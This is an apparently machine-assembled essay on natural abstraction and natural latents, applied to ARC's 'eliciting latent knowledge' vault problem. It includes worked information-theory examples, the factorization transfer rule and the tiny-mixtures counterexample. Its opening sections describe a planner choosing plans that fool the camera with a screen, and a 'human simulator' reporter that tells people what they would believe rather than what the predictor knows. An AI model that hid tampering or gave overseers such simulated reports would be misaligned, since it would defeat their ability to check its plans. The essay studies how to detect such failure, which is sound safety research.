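# Finding the natural abstractions in a predictor's own probability distribution

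## The problem: learning what a predictor expects, not only what it will show

Natural abstraction is a theory about which summaries of a complicated world a mind is likely to use. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, began developing it around 2020, and David Lorell later joined him. One of its main intended uses is to find hidden variables in the probabilities that a trained AI system assigns to future observations. People would recognise these variables as ordinary things, such as a diamond, a wall or the lighting of a room. They could then learn what the system predicts about the world as well as what it predicts their instruments will register.

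### The diamond and the screen

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a vault that holds a diamond and has so many sensors and actuators that its owner could never work out how to operate them all. The owner therefore trains a predictor. It takes the camera's video so far and a plan, which is a sequence of actuator settings, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that plan. The predictor is a probability distribution, P[Observations|Actions]. Saying that it "expects" something means only that it gives that thing a high probability.

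A second program, the planner, searches for plans whose forecast video still shows a diamond. People judge a sample of forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The planner uses that model to score far more plans than people could review.

A plan that keeps thieves out scores well, but so does a plan that lets a thief leave with the diamond and then puts a screen showing a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. If the picture is good enough, the forecasts for the two plans look the same, so the score doesn't favour the plan that keeps thieves out.

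ARC calls the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. ARC argues that a predictor must somehow take account of the tampering to forecast the picture on the screen correctly, but the tampering doesn't appear in the forecast video. The problem is to get the system to report such facts honestly, even when no person could check the answer.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues want a better solution, partly because a sufficiently complicated plan might defeat every camera at once, and partly because having to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own security system is already a bad position. They would rather ask the predictor. One could attach a second output to it, called the reporter, and train it on questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

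The training data can include reliable answers only for plans that people can follow, and at least two quite different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. ARC's "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, the translator searches the points for the diamond and outputs whether it is inside the vault. ARC's "human simulator" ignores those variables and outputs what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. The two agree on the easy cases, but on the screen plan the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes". Nothing in the training data favours the translator, and if the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistakes.

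Wentworth's approach instead starts before anyone asks the predictor a question, by searching its probability distribution for variables that a person would already have a name for. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns whether such variables should exist.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of one part of the world that keeps whatever matters to parts far away and drops the rest. A gas in a closed box is a simple example. Its molecules collide so chaotically that any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows until everything one knew about the individual molecules is useless for prediction. Only the number of molecules, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful for predicting the gas later.

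In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth stated the hypothesis as three separate claims. Evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

One claim, about physics, is that distant parts of the world share little information. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers fix its position and orientation, and a few more cover the lid. Wentworth supports the claim mathematically with a result he calls the telephone theorem. In a world where things act directly only on their neighbours, a message from far away passes through many intermediate layers, and noise in those layers destroys all information except what each layer passes on almost perfectly. Distance here means the number of layers an influence has to cross, which need not match the distance in metres.

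Another claim is that most of the information that survives at a distance is information that human concepts carry. On this view, the word "bottle" picks out roughly those few numbers, the bottle's shape and a handful of other properties, but not the details of individual molecules.

The remaining claim is that many different kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will come to use roughly the same summaries if they are selected for performing well in this world. This is the most contested of the three claims, and *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against it.

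How to describe these summaries mathematically is a separate question. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, distinguishes the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from what it calls the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. The first hypothesis might be true even if the second is false, in which case a calculation based on the second would return the wrong variables even if it were carried out without error.

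The idea goes back to *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020), which considered a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. The simulation would predict anything one could observe about the trees, but nothing in it would mark which molecules make up a tree. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee that a model has an identifiable representation of a tree. Yet in real neural networks trained only to predict, researchers had found single neurons or simple directions in the activations that respond to trees. Wentworth attributed this to limited capacity. A network of realistic size cannot pass around as much information at each step as a molecular simulation does, but a summary of the information relevant far away lets it predict distant things with little computation.

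In 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the idea, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and in 2022 he applied the idea to the vault. In his slides for a talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he says that most human concepts summarise what is relevant far away, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures arrive at approximately the same concepts.

His favourite argument that something like this has to be true comes from language. A small child learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them into apples and non-apples. Each labelled example supplies at most one bit, so a learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need about 2^1,000,000 of them. Since children manage with two, they must start from a very short list of candidates, and natural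 abstractions would explain where the list comes from. The argument establishes that people share some strong prior, but not that a neural network trained on video shares it too.

If the network does share it, the variables in the predictor's distribution for the vault would be ones people already have words for, and nobody would have to label the hard cases. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth also argues that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that no two of them lie arbitrarily close together. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but on his view two people who both have one will not have slightly different ones, so a rough indication of which concept is meant is enough. A commenter there distinguished between low-dimensional summaries being useful and each phenomenon having a unique natural one. Wentworth's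 supporters should probably keep this distinction in mind, because uniqueness would guarantee that a person and a machine end up with the same variable. The commenter did not believe in uniqueness, since cultures and even academic fields differ in their abstractions.

### Same predictions, different hidden variables

There is an obstacle that comes before any of this, and two video frames are enough to show it. Suppose the diamond may have a tiny flaw, and that each frame either shows a flaw or does not. A predictor assigns these probabilities to the four possible outcomes:

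| | Frame 2 shows a flaw | Frame 2 shows none |
|---|---|---|
| **Frame 1 shows a flaw** | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| **Frame 1 shows none** | 0.09 | 0.41 |

One model that produces this table contains a diamond that is flawed with probability 0.5. Each frame independently shows the diamond's true condition with probability 0.9, so the chance that both frames show a flaw is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

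Another model has no diamond. Frame 1 shows a flaw with probability 0.5, and frame 2 repeats whatever frame 1 showed with probability 0.82. Both frames show a flaw with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, as before, and the other three entries also match. Observing the two frames therefore cannot distinguish the models, even though only one of them contains the diamond that an owner worried about theft would want to ask about. Longer videos have the same problem, because a model with no objects can reproduce any distribution over videos by drawing each frame based on all the frames before it.

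Two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures, a problem that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine's position was more guarded than the usual retelling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* separates two doctrines that people often confuse. Indeterminacy of translation concerns language. For example, a foreign sentence might be translated as "There's a rabbit" or "Rabbithood is manifesting itself there", and either translation could serve equally well in conversation. Underdetermination, which is closer to the case of the two models, is the doctrine that rival theories might have all the same observable consequences.

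Some such rivals are trivial. Respelling "electron" throughout a physics textbook technically produces a different theory with the same predictions, but the difference doesn't matter. The worrying rivals are those that no reinterpretation of terms could turn into one another. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, called it "an open question" whether a complete theory of the world must have rivals like that. The table shows that they do exist for a pair of video frames. So the useful question is which hidden variables could be recovered by anyone with the same predictions from their own hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell set out to answer this question, which requires a way to measure how far one variable determines another.

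### Measuring what variables share

The same two frames serve for all the definitions. Call them X₁ and X₂, or X for the pair.

A **latent** is a variable that nobody observes directly. A rule P[Λ|X] defines the latent Λ by giving the probability of each of its values once the observables X are known. In the model with the diamond, Λ is the diamond's condition. Under the rule, the probability that the diamond is flawed is 0.405/0.41, or about 0.99, if both frames show a flaw; 0.5 if the frames disagree; and about 0.01 if neither shows a flaw. In the model without a diamond, the latent can be a copy of frame 1. Any such rule adds a latent without changing the table of predictions, so there are many latents to choose from.

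**Entropy**, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The formula is H(Y) = −Σ P[y] log₂ P[y], summed over the possible values of Y. If a diamond is flawed with probability 0.5, the entropy of whether it is flawed is 1 bit. If the probability is 0.25, the entropy falls to 0.81 bits, because guessing "not flawed" is right 75% of the time.

**Conditional entropy**, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X. Wentworth and Lorell use it to measure how far one variable is from determining another. Someone who has seen frame 1 still faces a 10% chance that the diamond's real condition is the opposite of what the frame showed, so H(Λ|X₁) is 0.47 bits. With a perfect camera, H(Λ|X₁) would be zero and Λ would be a function of X₁. The diamond's condition also leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about frame 1, so neither model's latent can be computed from the other's.

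**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X₁;X₂) = H(X₂) − H(X₂|X₁). Frame 2 has an entropy of 1 bit. It has an 18% chance of differing from frame 1, so knowing frame 1 leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about frame 2. The mutual information is the difference, 0.32 bits.

Two variables are **conditionally independent** given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any further information about the other. Given a flawed diamond, the chance that both frames show the flaw is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the product rule holds for the other outcomes too. When the diamond's condition is unknown, the frames are far from independent. Both show a flaw with probability 0.41, but if they were independent the probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The frames have 0.32 bits of mutual information, all of which comes from the diamond.

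The **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log₂ (P[x] / Q[x])

Let P be the table above, and let Q treat the frames as unrelated coin flips, with 0.25 in every cell. Then D_KL(P‖Q) = 0.82 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09/0.25), which comes to 0.32 bits. This is the same as the mutual information found earlier, because mutual information is the divergence of a joint distribution from the one that treats its parts as independent. The order of P and Q matters, since exchanging them gives 0.38 bits.

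Conditions such as independence almost never hold exactly in real data, but KL divergence can measure how nearly they hold. Wentworth and Lorell count a condition as satisfied to within an approximation error ε if the divergence between the actual distribution and its factored form under that condition is at most ε. In the example, "the frames are independent" holds to within 0.32 bits, and "the frames are independent given the diamond's condition" holds exactly.

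### The order of the work

To compute a latent, one must first choose a distribution, which can be either the predictor's own probabilities or the frequencies with which things happen in the world. One must also divide the observations into pieces, since a variable that makes whole video frames independent of one another may not do the same for patches within a single frame. Only after making both choices can one state the conditions under which anyone with the same predictions could recover a latent, and compute the latents that meet them. These steps concern only probabilities. It takes experiments on the network's internals to find out whether its own calculations use the resulting variables, and experiments on people to find out whether a person can look at one of them and recognise the diamond. The earlier steps do not guarantee that a person will recognise a variable, because it could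 pass every mathematical test and still be something nobody has a word for.

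## Choosing the distribution: the predictor's own or the true one

One could look for the diamond in either the predictor's own distribution or the true distribution, which is how often each video would occur in the world. The two would be identical if training were perfect, but in practice they differ. For the vault, Wentworth chose the predictor's own distribution and did not claim that it was the true one.

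The predictor's own distribution is the right choice because the owner wants to know whether the predictor expects a thief to put up a screen. Suppose the predictor badly underestimates thieves and, under some plan, gives a screen almost no chance when one is nearly certain. Anyone who used the true distribution to infer the predictor's expectations would get them wrong. An owner who had the true distribution would also not need a predictor.

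Nobody has the true distribution. We can get the predictor's probability for any video under any plan, including untried plans, but we see only one actual outcome for each plan that someone carries out.

### Probability in a deterministic world

It isn't clear that a true distribution exists. If physics is deterministic, the present state of the world fixes every future video, and the true distribution gives one video a probability of 1. Every entropy is then zero, so no frame carries information about any other. Every independence condition holds trivially, whether or not the vault contains a diamond, and the distribution has no useful latents.

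Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put this difficulty to Wentworth in their 2022 interview. Wentworth answered that chaos magnifies ignorance about billiard balls as it does about the box of gas, with each collision roughly doubling any error in what one knows about a ball's direction. (An error of one nanometre that doubled at every collision would exceed the width of a ball after 26 of them.) A person with a ruler always starts with some error, because many different arrangements of the balls look the same to them.

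Filan objected that in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he accepts, different starting states always lead to different later states, so physics never loses information. Wentworth replied that the information is lost in the step from the state of the balls to what the observer sees of them. Filan then asked why chaos doesn't help the observer, since sensitive dependence means the balls are in effect measuring one another very precisely. Wentworth replied that they measure only particular things precisely. If an observer tracks the first ten binary digits of a chaotic quantity, those digits depend on the first eleven digits of the starting value at the second step and the first twelve at the third. By the hundredth step they depend on more than a hundred digits, but ten digits can still hold only ten bits of information about them.

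He also argued that an observer is part of the world and contains far fewer atoms than the rest of it, so the observer's state cannot encode the rest unless the rest has some extremely simple structure. Filan wondered whether it might have one, since the universe is thought to have begun in a state of low entropy, but they left that question open.

On this account, probabilities describe what an observer with certain instruments can know, and a better instrument gives a different distribution. We can still define true frequencies once we settle what counts as another trial of the same kind. This is easy for two sensors in ordinary use, because we can read them ten thousand times and count. For a plan that the vault will carry out once, we have to choose which other plans, vaults and thieves are similar enough to include, and the frequencies depend on that choice, which we don't have to make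 if we use the predictor's own distribution.

### A common cause that does not exist

Where frequencies do make sense, they can differ from the predictor's probabilities in ways that change which latents exist. Suppose two sensors in the vault each report 0 or 1 with equal frequency, independently of each other. The predictor learned about them from a period when both ran off the same faulty power supply, and it still assigns probability 0.9 to their agreeing.

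| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | World (P) | Predictor (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Under Q, each sensor alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and reading one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. So the predictor's distribution contains 0.531 bits of shared information that the world does not.

The predictor's distribution also allows for a hidden cause that explains the agreement. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works through the same pair of bits. The simplest latent that accounts for all of the agreement is a hidden fair bit that each sensor misreports about 5.3% of the time, and it carries 0.873 bits of information about the two sensors. Someone who analysed the predictor would find this bit and perhaps recognise it as the state of the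 old power supply. They would be right about what the predictor expects, even though the two sensors are unrelated in the world itself.

The mistake raises the predictor's log loss, the usual measure of error in training, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever happened. In the world, the sensors agree half the time, for a loss of 1.152 bits, and disagree half the time, for a loss of 4.322 bits, so the average loss is 2.737 bits per pair. A predictor that used the true frequencies would average 2 bits. The difference, 0.737 bits, is exactly D_KL(P‖Q). In general, the average log loss equals the entropy of the true distribution, which no predictor can avoid, plus the divergence of the predictor's distribution from the true one.

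### Carrying a condition from the predictor to the world

The predictor's excess log loss also limits how wrong its latents can be about the world. Wentworth and Lorell prove this rule, which they call Factorization Transfer, in an appendix to their 2025 paper. If the predictor's distribution Q satisfies an independence condition exactly, and the excess log loss D_KL(P‖Q) is at most ε, then the true distribution P satisfies the same condition to within ε.

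To use the rule on a latent, one first has to give the world the latent. The predictor's rule Q[Λ|X] says how to draw the hidden bit once the sensors have reported, and nothing prevents anyone from applying it to real reports. This defines a joint distribution P[X,Λ] = P[X] Q[Λ|X]. The same rule appears in both joint distributions and cancels inside the logarithm, so adding the latent costs nothing:

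D_KL(P[X,Λ] ‖ Q[X,Λ]) = D_KL(P[X] ‖ Q[X]) ≤ ε

Now suppose that the sensors are independent given Λ in the predictor's distribution, so that Q[X,Λ] = Q[Λ] Q[X₁|Λ] Q[X₂|Λ]. The divergence then splits into two parts. The first is D_KL(P[X,Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X₁|Λ] P[X₂|Λ]), the error that remains after replacing each of Q's three factors with the corresponding factor from P. By definition, this is the amount by which the world fails the condition. The second is the average divergence between P's factors and Q's. Since the second part can't be negative, the failure in the world can't be larger than ε.

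In the sensor example the bound is 0.737 bits. If one draws the predictor's hidden bit for real pairs of reports, the sensors have 0.112 bits of mutual information given that bit, well within the bound. The mismatched factors account for the remaining 0.625 bits of the bound. But the real sensors share no information without the hidden bit, so conditioning on it creates a small dependence. The transfer rule guarantees that a latent which separates the observables in the predictor's distribution will nearly separate them in the world, but not that the observables were dependent in the world to begin with.

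The rule is more reassuring about what the predictor could have missed. If the predictor treated the sensors as independent when they really agreed 90% of the time, its excess loss would be 0.531 bits per pair, which is all the information they share. A predictor with very low excess loss therefore cannot treat two variables as exactly independent when they share a lot of information.

In practice, nobody can observe the excess directly. Testing the predictor on real pairs gives a loss of 2.737 bits, and only someone who already knows the true frequencies can tell that 2 of those bits were unavoidable. A better predictor of the same data would show that at least part of the loss was avoidable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none of it was.

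### Where low loss gives no protection

To carry a condition from the world to the predictor, we need the other divergence. If the world satisfies a condition exactly, the predictor satisfies it to within D_KL(Q‖P). That divergence is 0.531 bits in the sensor example, but in general it can be enormous while the loss stays tiny. Log loss averages over what happens in the world, so giving probability to events that never happen raises the loss only by taking probability away from events that do.

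Suppose two cameras share no information, but a predictor gives a 1% chance to a fault that never occurs, in which both show the same screen of static, made up of a million random bits. The predictor spreads the other 99% of its probability correctly, so its excess loss is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits per forecast, which is too small to stand out in any ordinary amount of training. Yet its distribution contains about 10,000 bits of information shared between the cameras (1% of a million), and D_KL(Q‖P) is infinite. Good training therefore does not guarantee that the predictor's latents are also the world's latents.

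Errors don't simply add up, either. Most latents meet their conditions only approximately, and one might hope that if the predictor is within δ of satisfying a condition and the world is within ε of the predictor, then the world is within δ + ε of satisfying it. KL divergence does not obey that rule. Let R be the version of Q that satisfies the condition exactly, built from Q's own factors. Then

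D_KL(P‖R) = D_KL(P‖Q) + the average of log₂(Q/R) under P

The error δ is also an average of log₂(Q/R), but under Q. An outcome with very low probability under Q contributes almost nothing to δ, even if its probability under R is very different. If that outcome is common in the world, it can dominate the average under P.

Some exact conditions are also harder to meet than others. There is always a latent that makes two observables exactly independent, because a copy of either one will do. A latent that can be worked out with certainty from each observable separately is much more fragile. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, two sensors report the same fair bit, and that bit is such a latent. If noise replaces one report with a random bit 1% of the time, the reports still share 0.955 bits of information, but nothing can be worked out with certainty from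 each report separately.

The vault adds a further problem because the predictor gives a separate distribution for each plan. The transfer rule applies to one plan at a time, with that plan's excess loss as ε, whereas training reduces the average over the plans in the training data. If one training plan in a million leads to a screen, an excess loss of 1,000 bits on those plans adds only 0.001 bits to the average. The planner searches for unusual plans that score well, so this problem weakens inferences from the predictor to the world where the owner most needs them. It does not affect what we can learn about the predictor from its distribution.

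### Two agents who nearly agree

The failure of errors to add up also limits the theory when it compares two minds. For a latent to be natural, the observables must be independent given the latent, and each observable alone must be enough to work the latent out. The main theorem assumes that both minds make exactly the same predictions, which two real minds never will. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth published in June 2024, shows by counterexample that two minds with nearly the same predictions need not have nearly the same natural latents.

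A million random bits go into a communication channel. If the channel works, the output is a copy of the input. If it is broken, the output is a million fresh random bits. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

The message is a natural latent for Alice, because she can read it at either end. Bob's natural latent is empty, a variable with only one possible value, because what he sees at one end gives him no information about the other. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit (a million times 2⁻⁵⁰) under the distribution of the person it belongs to. The two distributions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent carries a million bits of information about the channel and Bob's carries none.

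The numbers can be made arbitrarily extreme. If the message has N bits and the unlikely alternative has probability 2⁻ᴹ, the latents are natural to within about N/2ᴹ bits and the divergences are about M bits, but the latents differ by N bits. Increasing M by 1 halves the errors and adds only one bit to each divergence.

This is consistent with the transfer rule because the rule requires exact independence, and Bob's distribution is only almost independent. The exactly independent distribution closest to Bob's is the one for a channel that is certainly broken. Alice's distribution is only 50 bits away from Bob's but a million bits away from that one, so the rule allows hers to violate independence by a million bits, and it does. The formula for errors splits the million bits into two parts. Alice expects the output to match the input. Bob gives matching outputs a tiny probability, but it is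 still 2^999,950 times their probability under the certainly broken channel. The average of log₂(Q/R) under Alice's distribution is therefore about 999,950 bits, and the 50 bits between Alice and Bob make up the rest.

Alice and Bob may not be as close to agreement as the example suggests. Fifty bits is small next to a million, but it is the evidence needed to overturn odds of 10¹⁵ to one, and a commenter on the tiny-mixtures post said the two live in very different worlds. Another compared them to neuroscientists with rival theories of the brain, who might reasonably change all their concepts after reading one short, decisive paper. Others doubted that two sets of training data would differ in this way, or suggested that a sensible agent would keep separate latents for the working and broken channels and weigh the two hypotheses. These seem like good reasons to doubt that the example is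 typical. A predictor in Bob's position would incur 50 bits of excess loss every time a working channel carried a message, and training on even a modest number of messages would correct it. The danger is greatest in situations that the training data hardly cover.

Wentworth considered replacing KL divergence with a stricter measure of closeness, but was reluctant to give up KL's connections to information theory and thermodynamics. He had more success constructing the latent by resampling, which redraws each observable from its distribution given all the others. Alice's latent then nearly always contains the message, while Bob's, which was empty, is nearly always random noise and has a tiny chance of containing the message. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but if Alice and Bob are told the same value of the latent, their conclusions about the channel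 differ by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 he added a proof that resampling gives some bound of this kind for any two distributions. He called the bound mediocre, and it grows with the number of observables.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, a follow-up from later in 2024, suggests a way to detect such cases. It considers a weighted average of several models, for example models of share prices with "market conditions" as the latent. If the latent remains natural as the weights change, it is approximately natural in every model in the average. If one of the models returned random prices, the latent would no longer be natural when that model was given more weight. Alice's and Bob's original latents both fail this test. At equal weights on the working and the broken channel, the empty latent leaves about 500,000 bits of dependence unexplained, and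 the output leaves about 500,000 bits of uncertainty about the message.

### The world that people and machines share

All this makes it harder to argue that people will recognise what they find in a predictor. People learned their concepts from the world, and so, one hopes, did the predictor. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the theory as a bridge between a network's internal model and a person's. In the toy picture Wentworth and Lorell offer for their mathematics, different agents use different latents to model a single set of true frequencies. They describe this picture as a convenient starting point and probably not the most general one. If it is right, the owner and the predictor share the concept of a diamond because both have had to deal with diamonds. A latent that exists only in the predictor's distribution, like the phantom power supply, may then be one the owner has no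 word for.

This is the best reason to care about the true distribution, and Wentworth partly accepts it in one of his proposed repairs for the tiny-mixtures problem. Under this repair, both agents would look for latents that are natural in the true distribution, as far as they can tell. Neither agent can observe the whole true distribution, so each must rely on its own estimate.

People recognise each other's concepts because their expectations agree, more than because they share a world. Eighteenth-century chemists understood one another when they talked about phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, because they had the same expectations about it. Sharing a world also doesn't guarantee that two people's concepts match perfectly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a July 2026 post, considers two people who watch one room through different cameras. It proves that if the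 feeds are jointly Gaussian and imperfectly correlated, no informative concept can be recovered exactly from each feed alone.

It makes sense to compute latents from the predictor's distribution and then test them on real observations. If a latent also explains a dependence in the world, people have had the chance to form the same concept, so the latent is a good candidate for the meaning of a word they already use. If it explains a dependence that the real observations lack, the predictor has probably made a mistake, and the owner would want to know before running the plan. When nobody has tried a plan, there are no observations of it, so only the predictor's distribution is available.

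### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

For a language model, the choice of distribution depends on how far its training has gone. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives a distribution over whole texts, which is the predictor's distribution. Training reduces log loss on a large collection of documents, so the true distribution in the transfer rule is the frequency of texts like those in the collection, not of the events they describe. If people often repeat a falsehood, a perfect predictor of their writing will give that falsehood a high probability.

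Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs its developers want, changes what the probabilities mean. Afterwards, they describe what the model tends to write and may not estimate any true frequencies. A common version maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original. In the solution, each output's probability is its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is that output's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

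Suppose a pretrained model writes two independent fair bits, and developers reward it for making them agree, with r/β equal to ln 9, or about 2.2. The two agreeing pairs then have probability 0.45 each, and the two disagreeing pairs 0.05 each. The mistaken predictor's table for the sensors has the same probabilities, and so the same 0.531 bits of shared information. But this model's bits match because training rewarded matching, not because it is mistaken about a sensor, so a latent found in its outputs would reveal something about the reward.

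For a model after reinforcement learning, the tokens it writes are its actions, so P[Observations|Actions] has to mean the probabilities it assigns to tokens from outside, such as a user's reply or the output of a program it has run, given the tokens it wrote. Developers usually leave outside tokens out of the reward-based updates, so the model's predictions of them may have become less accurate since pretraining, but anyone can check these predictions by measuring log loss on the tokens that arrive. Using the pretrained version instead avoids the effects of the reward, but it gives the probabilities of a different model from the one in use. Asking the finished model to state a probability in words isn't conclusive either, because training may have rewarded that answer too.

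## Dividing observations and actions into variables

The vault's video is a long list of pixel values. Before looking for natural latents in it, we have to decide whether an observable is a frame, a patch of a frame or something larger, and different choices give different latents.

### Frames, patches and triples of frames

For example, a video might have two frames with two patches each. The left patch shows part of the diamond, which may have a flaw, and the right patch shows part of the wall, which may have a stain. Neither mark changes between frames. The lamp is either bright or dim in each frame. Each patch shows its own mark and the lamp's brightness in that frame without error. The flaw, the stain and the two brightnesses are independent fair bits.

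| Division | What the pieces share | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 and frame 2 | 2 bits | The flaw and the stain |
| The two patches of frame 1 | 1 bit | The brightness in frame 1 |
| Both left patches and both right patches | 2 bits | The brightness in each frame |
| All four patches separately | 1 bit for some pairs, nothing for others | None |

Four separate patches have no natural latent because the left patch of frame 1 and the right patch of frame 2 share no information. Any variable that one could work out from each patch alone would therefore contain no information, so it couldn't explain why the two patches of one frame are equally bright.

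Real footage behaves in much the same way. The frames of a long video share the diamond's shape, the way it reflects light, its small flaws and the look of the vault. A speck that appears only in frames 192 and 193 is not part of what the frames share. Patches within one frame share the lighting and the diamond's position and orientation, since a few patches of the diamond are enough to predict how the others look.

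The laws of motion appear only when each variable covers several frames. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and records many separate falls. One frame gives a height, two give a speed, and three give an acceleration. If the heights in three successive frames are h₁, h₂ and h₃, then h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ is −9.8 cm in every fall, whatever the starting height and speed. The strength of gravity is therefore a natural latent when each observable is three successive frames from a different fall, but not when each is a single frame, because a single height gives almost no information about gravity.

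Wentworth considers latents of this kind especially important for the vault. Once a screen hides the diamond, an efficient predictor may never calculate where the diamond is, because its location doesn't affect the video. Someone who had recovered the laws of motion from the predictor's distribution could do that calculation, starting from the last frames in which the diamond was visible.

### Why larger pieces help

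Suppose a die is either fair, with a 1/6 chance of a six, or loaded, with a 1/3 chance, and the two are equally likely. Someone rolls it 1,000 times and records only whether each roll is a six. Seeing one roll leaves 0.97 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which die it is. A block of 500 rolls contains about 83 sixes if the die is fair and about 167 if it is loaded, so seeing one block leaves less than 0.0001 bits. Given the type of die, the rolls are independent, and so are the blocks. The type of die is therefore very nearly a natural latent over two blocks of 500, but far from one over 1,000 separate rolls.

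Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a die whose bias could be anything. Any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. But the error bound they prove grows with the number of observables, so it is poor for 1,000 and much better for two. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes grouping observables into blocks as a way to turn weak redundancy, in which any single observable can be left out, into strong redundancy, in which any single observable is enough. Two or three blocks are enough to show that two agents' latents match.

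Grouping variables into blocks removes anything shared only within a block. This often helps. Neighbouring regions of a gas, for example, affect each other directly, in ways that the temperature doesn't explain, and using large regions with gaps between them avoids the problem. But grouping can also remove something we want to find, such as a visitor who stands in view for the first 400 frames of a 1,000-frame video. The visitor is part of what the two observables share if they are the odd and even frames, but not if they are the first and second halves.

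### Does the division presuppose the concept?

No single atom distinguishes a dog from a cat, but larger pieces of the dog do, such as its face, bark or genome. Choosing those pieces seems to require already knowing what matters about dogs, in which case the calculation only returns a concept we put into it. The same problem arises in the vault example if we start from "the patches that show the diamond".

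The usual reply is that a good latent remains a latent under many different divisions. Sorting animals by genome or by appearance gives roughly the same group of dogs, so the choice of properties hardly matters. Similarly, the diamond's flaw is common to the two halves of the video, to the odd and even frames, and to almost any two large random sets of frames, whereas the visitor is not common to both sets in all of these divisions.

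We can also define a group by its members' properties, and the members by the group, without a vicious circle. Clustering algorithms routinely do this by assigning each animal to the nearest group, recalculating each group's average, and repeating until nothing changes. Different starting points sometimes lead to different answers, but usually only to a few.

This seems a good reply to the objection that one has to know about diamonds beforehand, because the camera's designer chose its pixels and frames without diamonds in mind. It is weaker evidence that the division is harmless. In the two-frame example, regrouping whole frames cannot reveal the brightness, because it changes from one frame to the next. Trying every division would not work either. Even 20 frames can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and many sets of things share something that nobody cares about, as any set of grey,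 three-legged dogs does.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the two agents can agree on some division. This assumption is mild for the vault, because the owner and the predictor work with the same pixels, but it would be stronger for two agents with different senses.

### One plan or many

For a fixed plan, P[Observations|Actions] is an ordinary distribution over videos, and one can look for latents in it as before. This is the simplest way to treat actions, but it gives a separate set of latents for each plan.

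Pooling the plans without recording which is which creates a new problem, because the frames can then share information that only identifies the plan, which the owner already knew. Suppose one plan keeps the lamp bright throughout and another keeps it dim. Under either plan alone, the brightness is certain, so the frames share no information about it. In an equal mixture of the two plans, every frame reveals the brightness, so the frames all share 1 bit, which identifies the plan.

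A latent that persists across plans should have a single rule, P[Λ|X], that meets the conditions under each plan separately. "The flaw visible in the frames" can meet them for plans that move the lamp or lock a door. It may fail for a plan that covers the camera, and that failure is useful when comparing two plans. Anything settled before the plan begins, such as whether the diamond had a flaw that morning, should have the same probability under every plan. If its probability changes with the plan, the predictor is treating the choice of plan as evidence about the past.

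### Conditioning on an action and intervening with it

A predictor trained on records of someone else's choices easily makes this mistake. Let S be a fair bit that is 1 if a thief is outside. A guard hears the thief and bolts the door only when there is one, so the action A equals S. A camera outside shows whether a thief is there, so the observation O also equals S. In the guard's records,

P(O=1|A=1) = Σ P(O=1|S=s) P(S=s|A=1) = 1

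If the owner bolts the door without knowing whether there is a thief, the action carries no information about S:

P(O=1|do(A=1)) = Σ P(O=1|S=s) P(S=s) = 0.5

The notation do(A=1), from causal inference, means that someone sets A to 1, overriding whatever normally determines the action. A planner that used the first probability would leave the door unbolted to keep thieves away.

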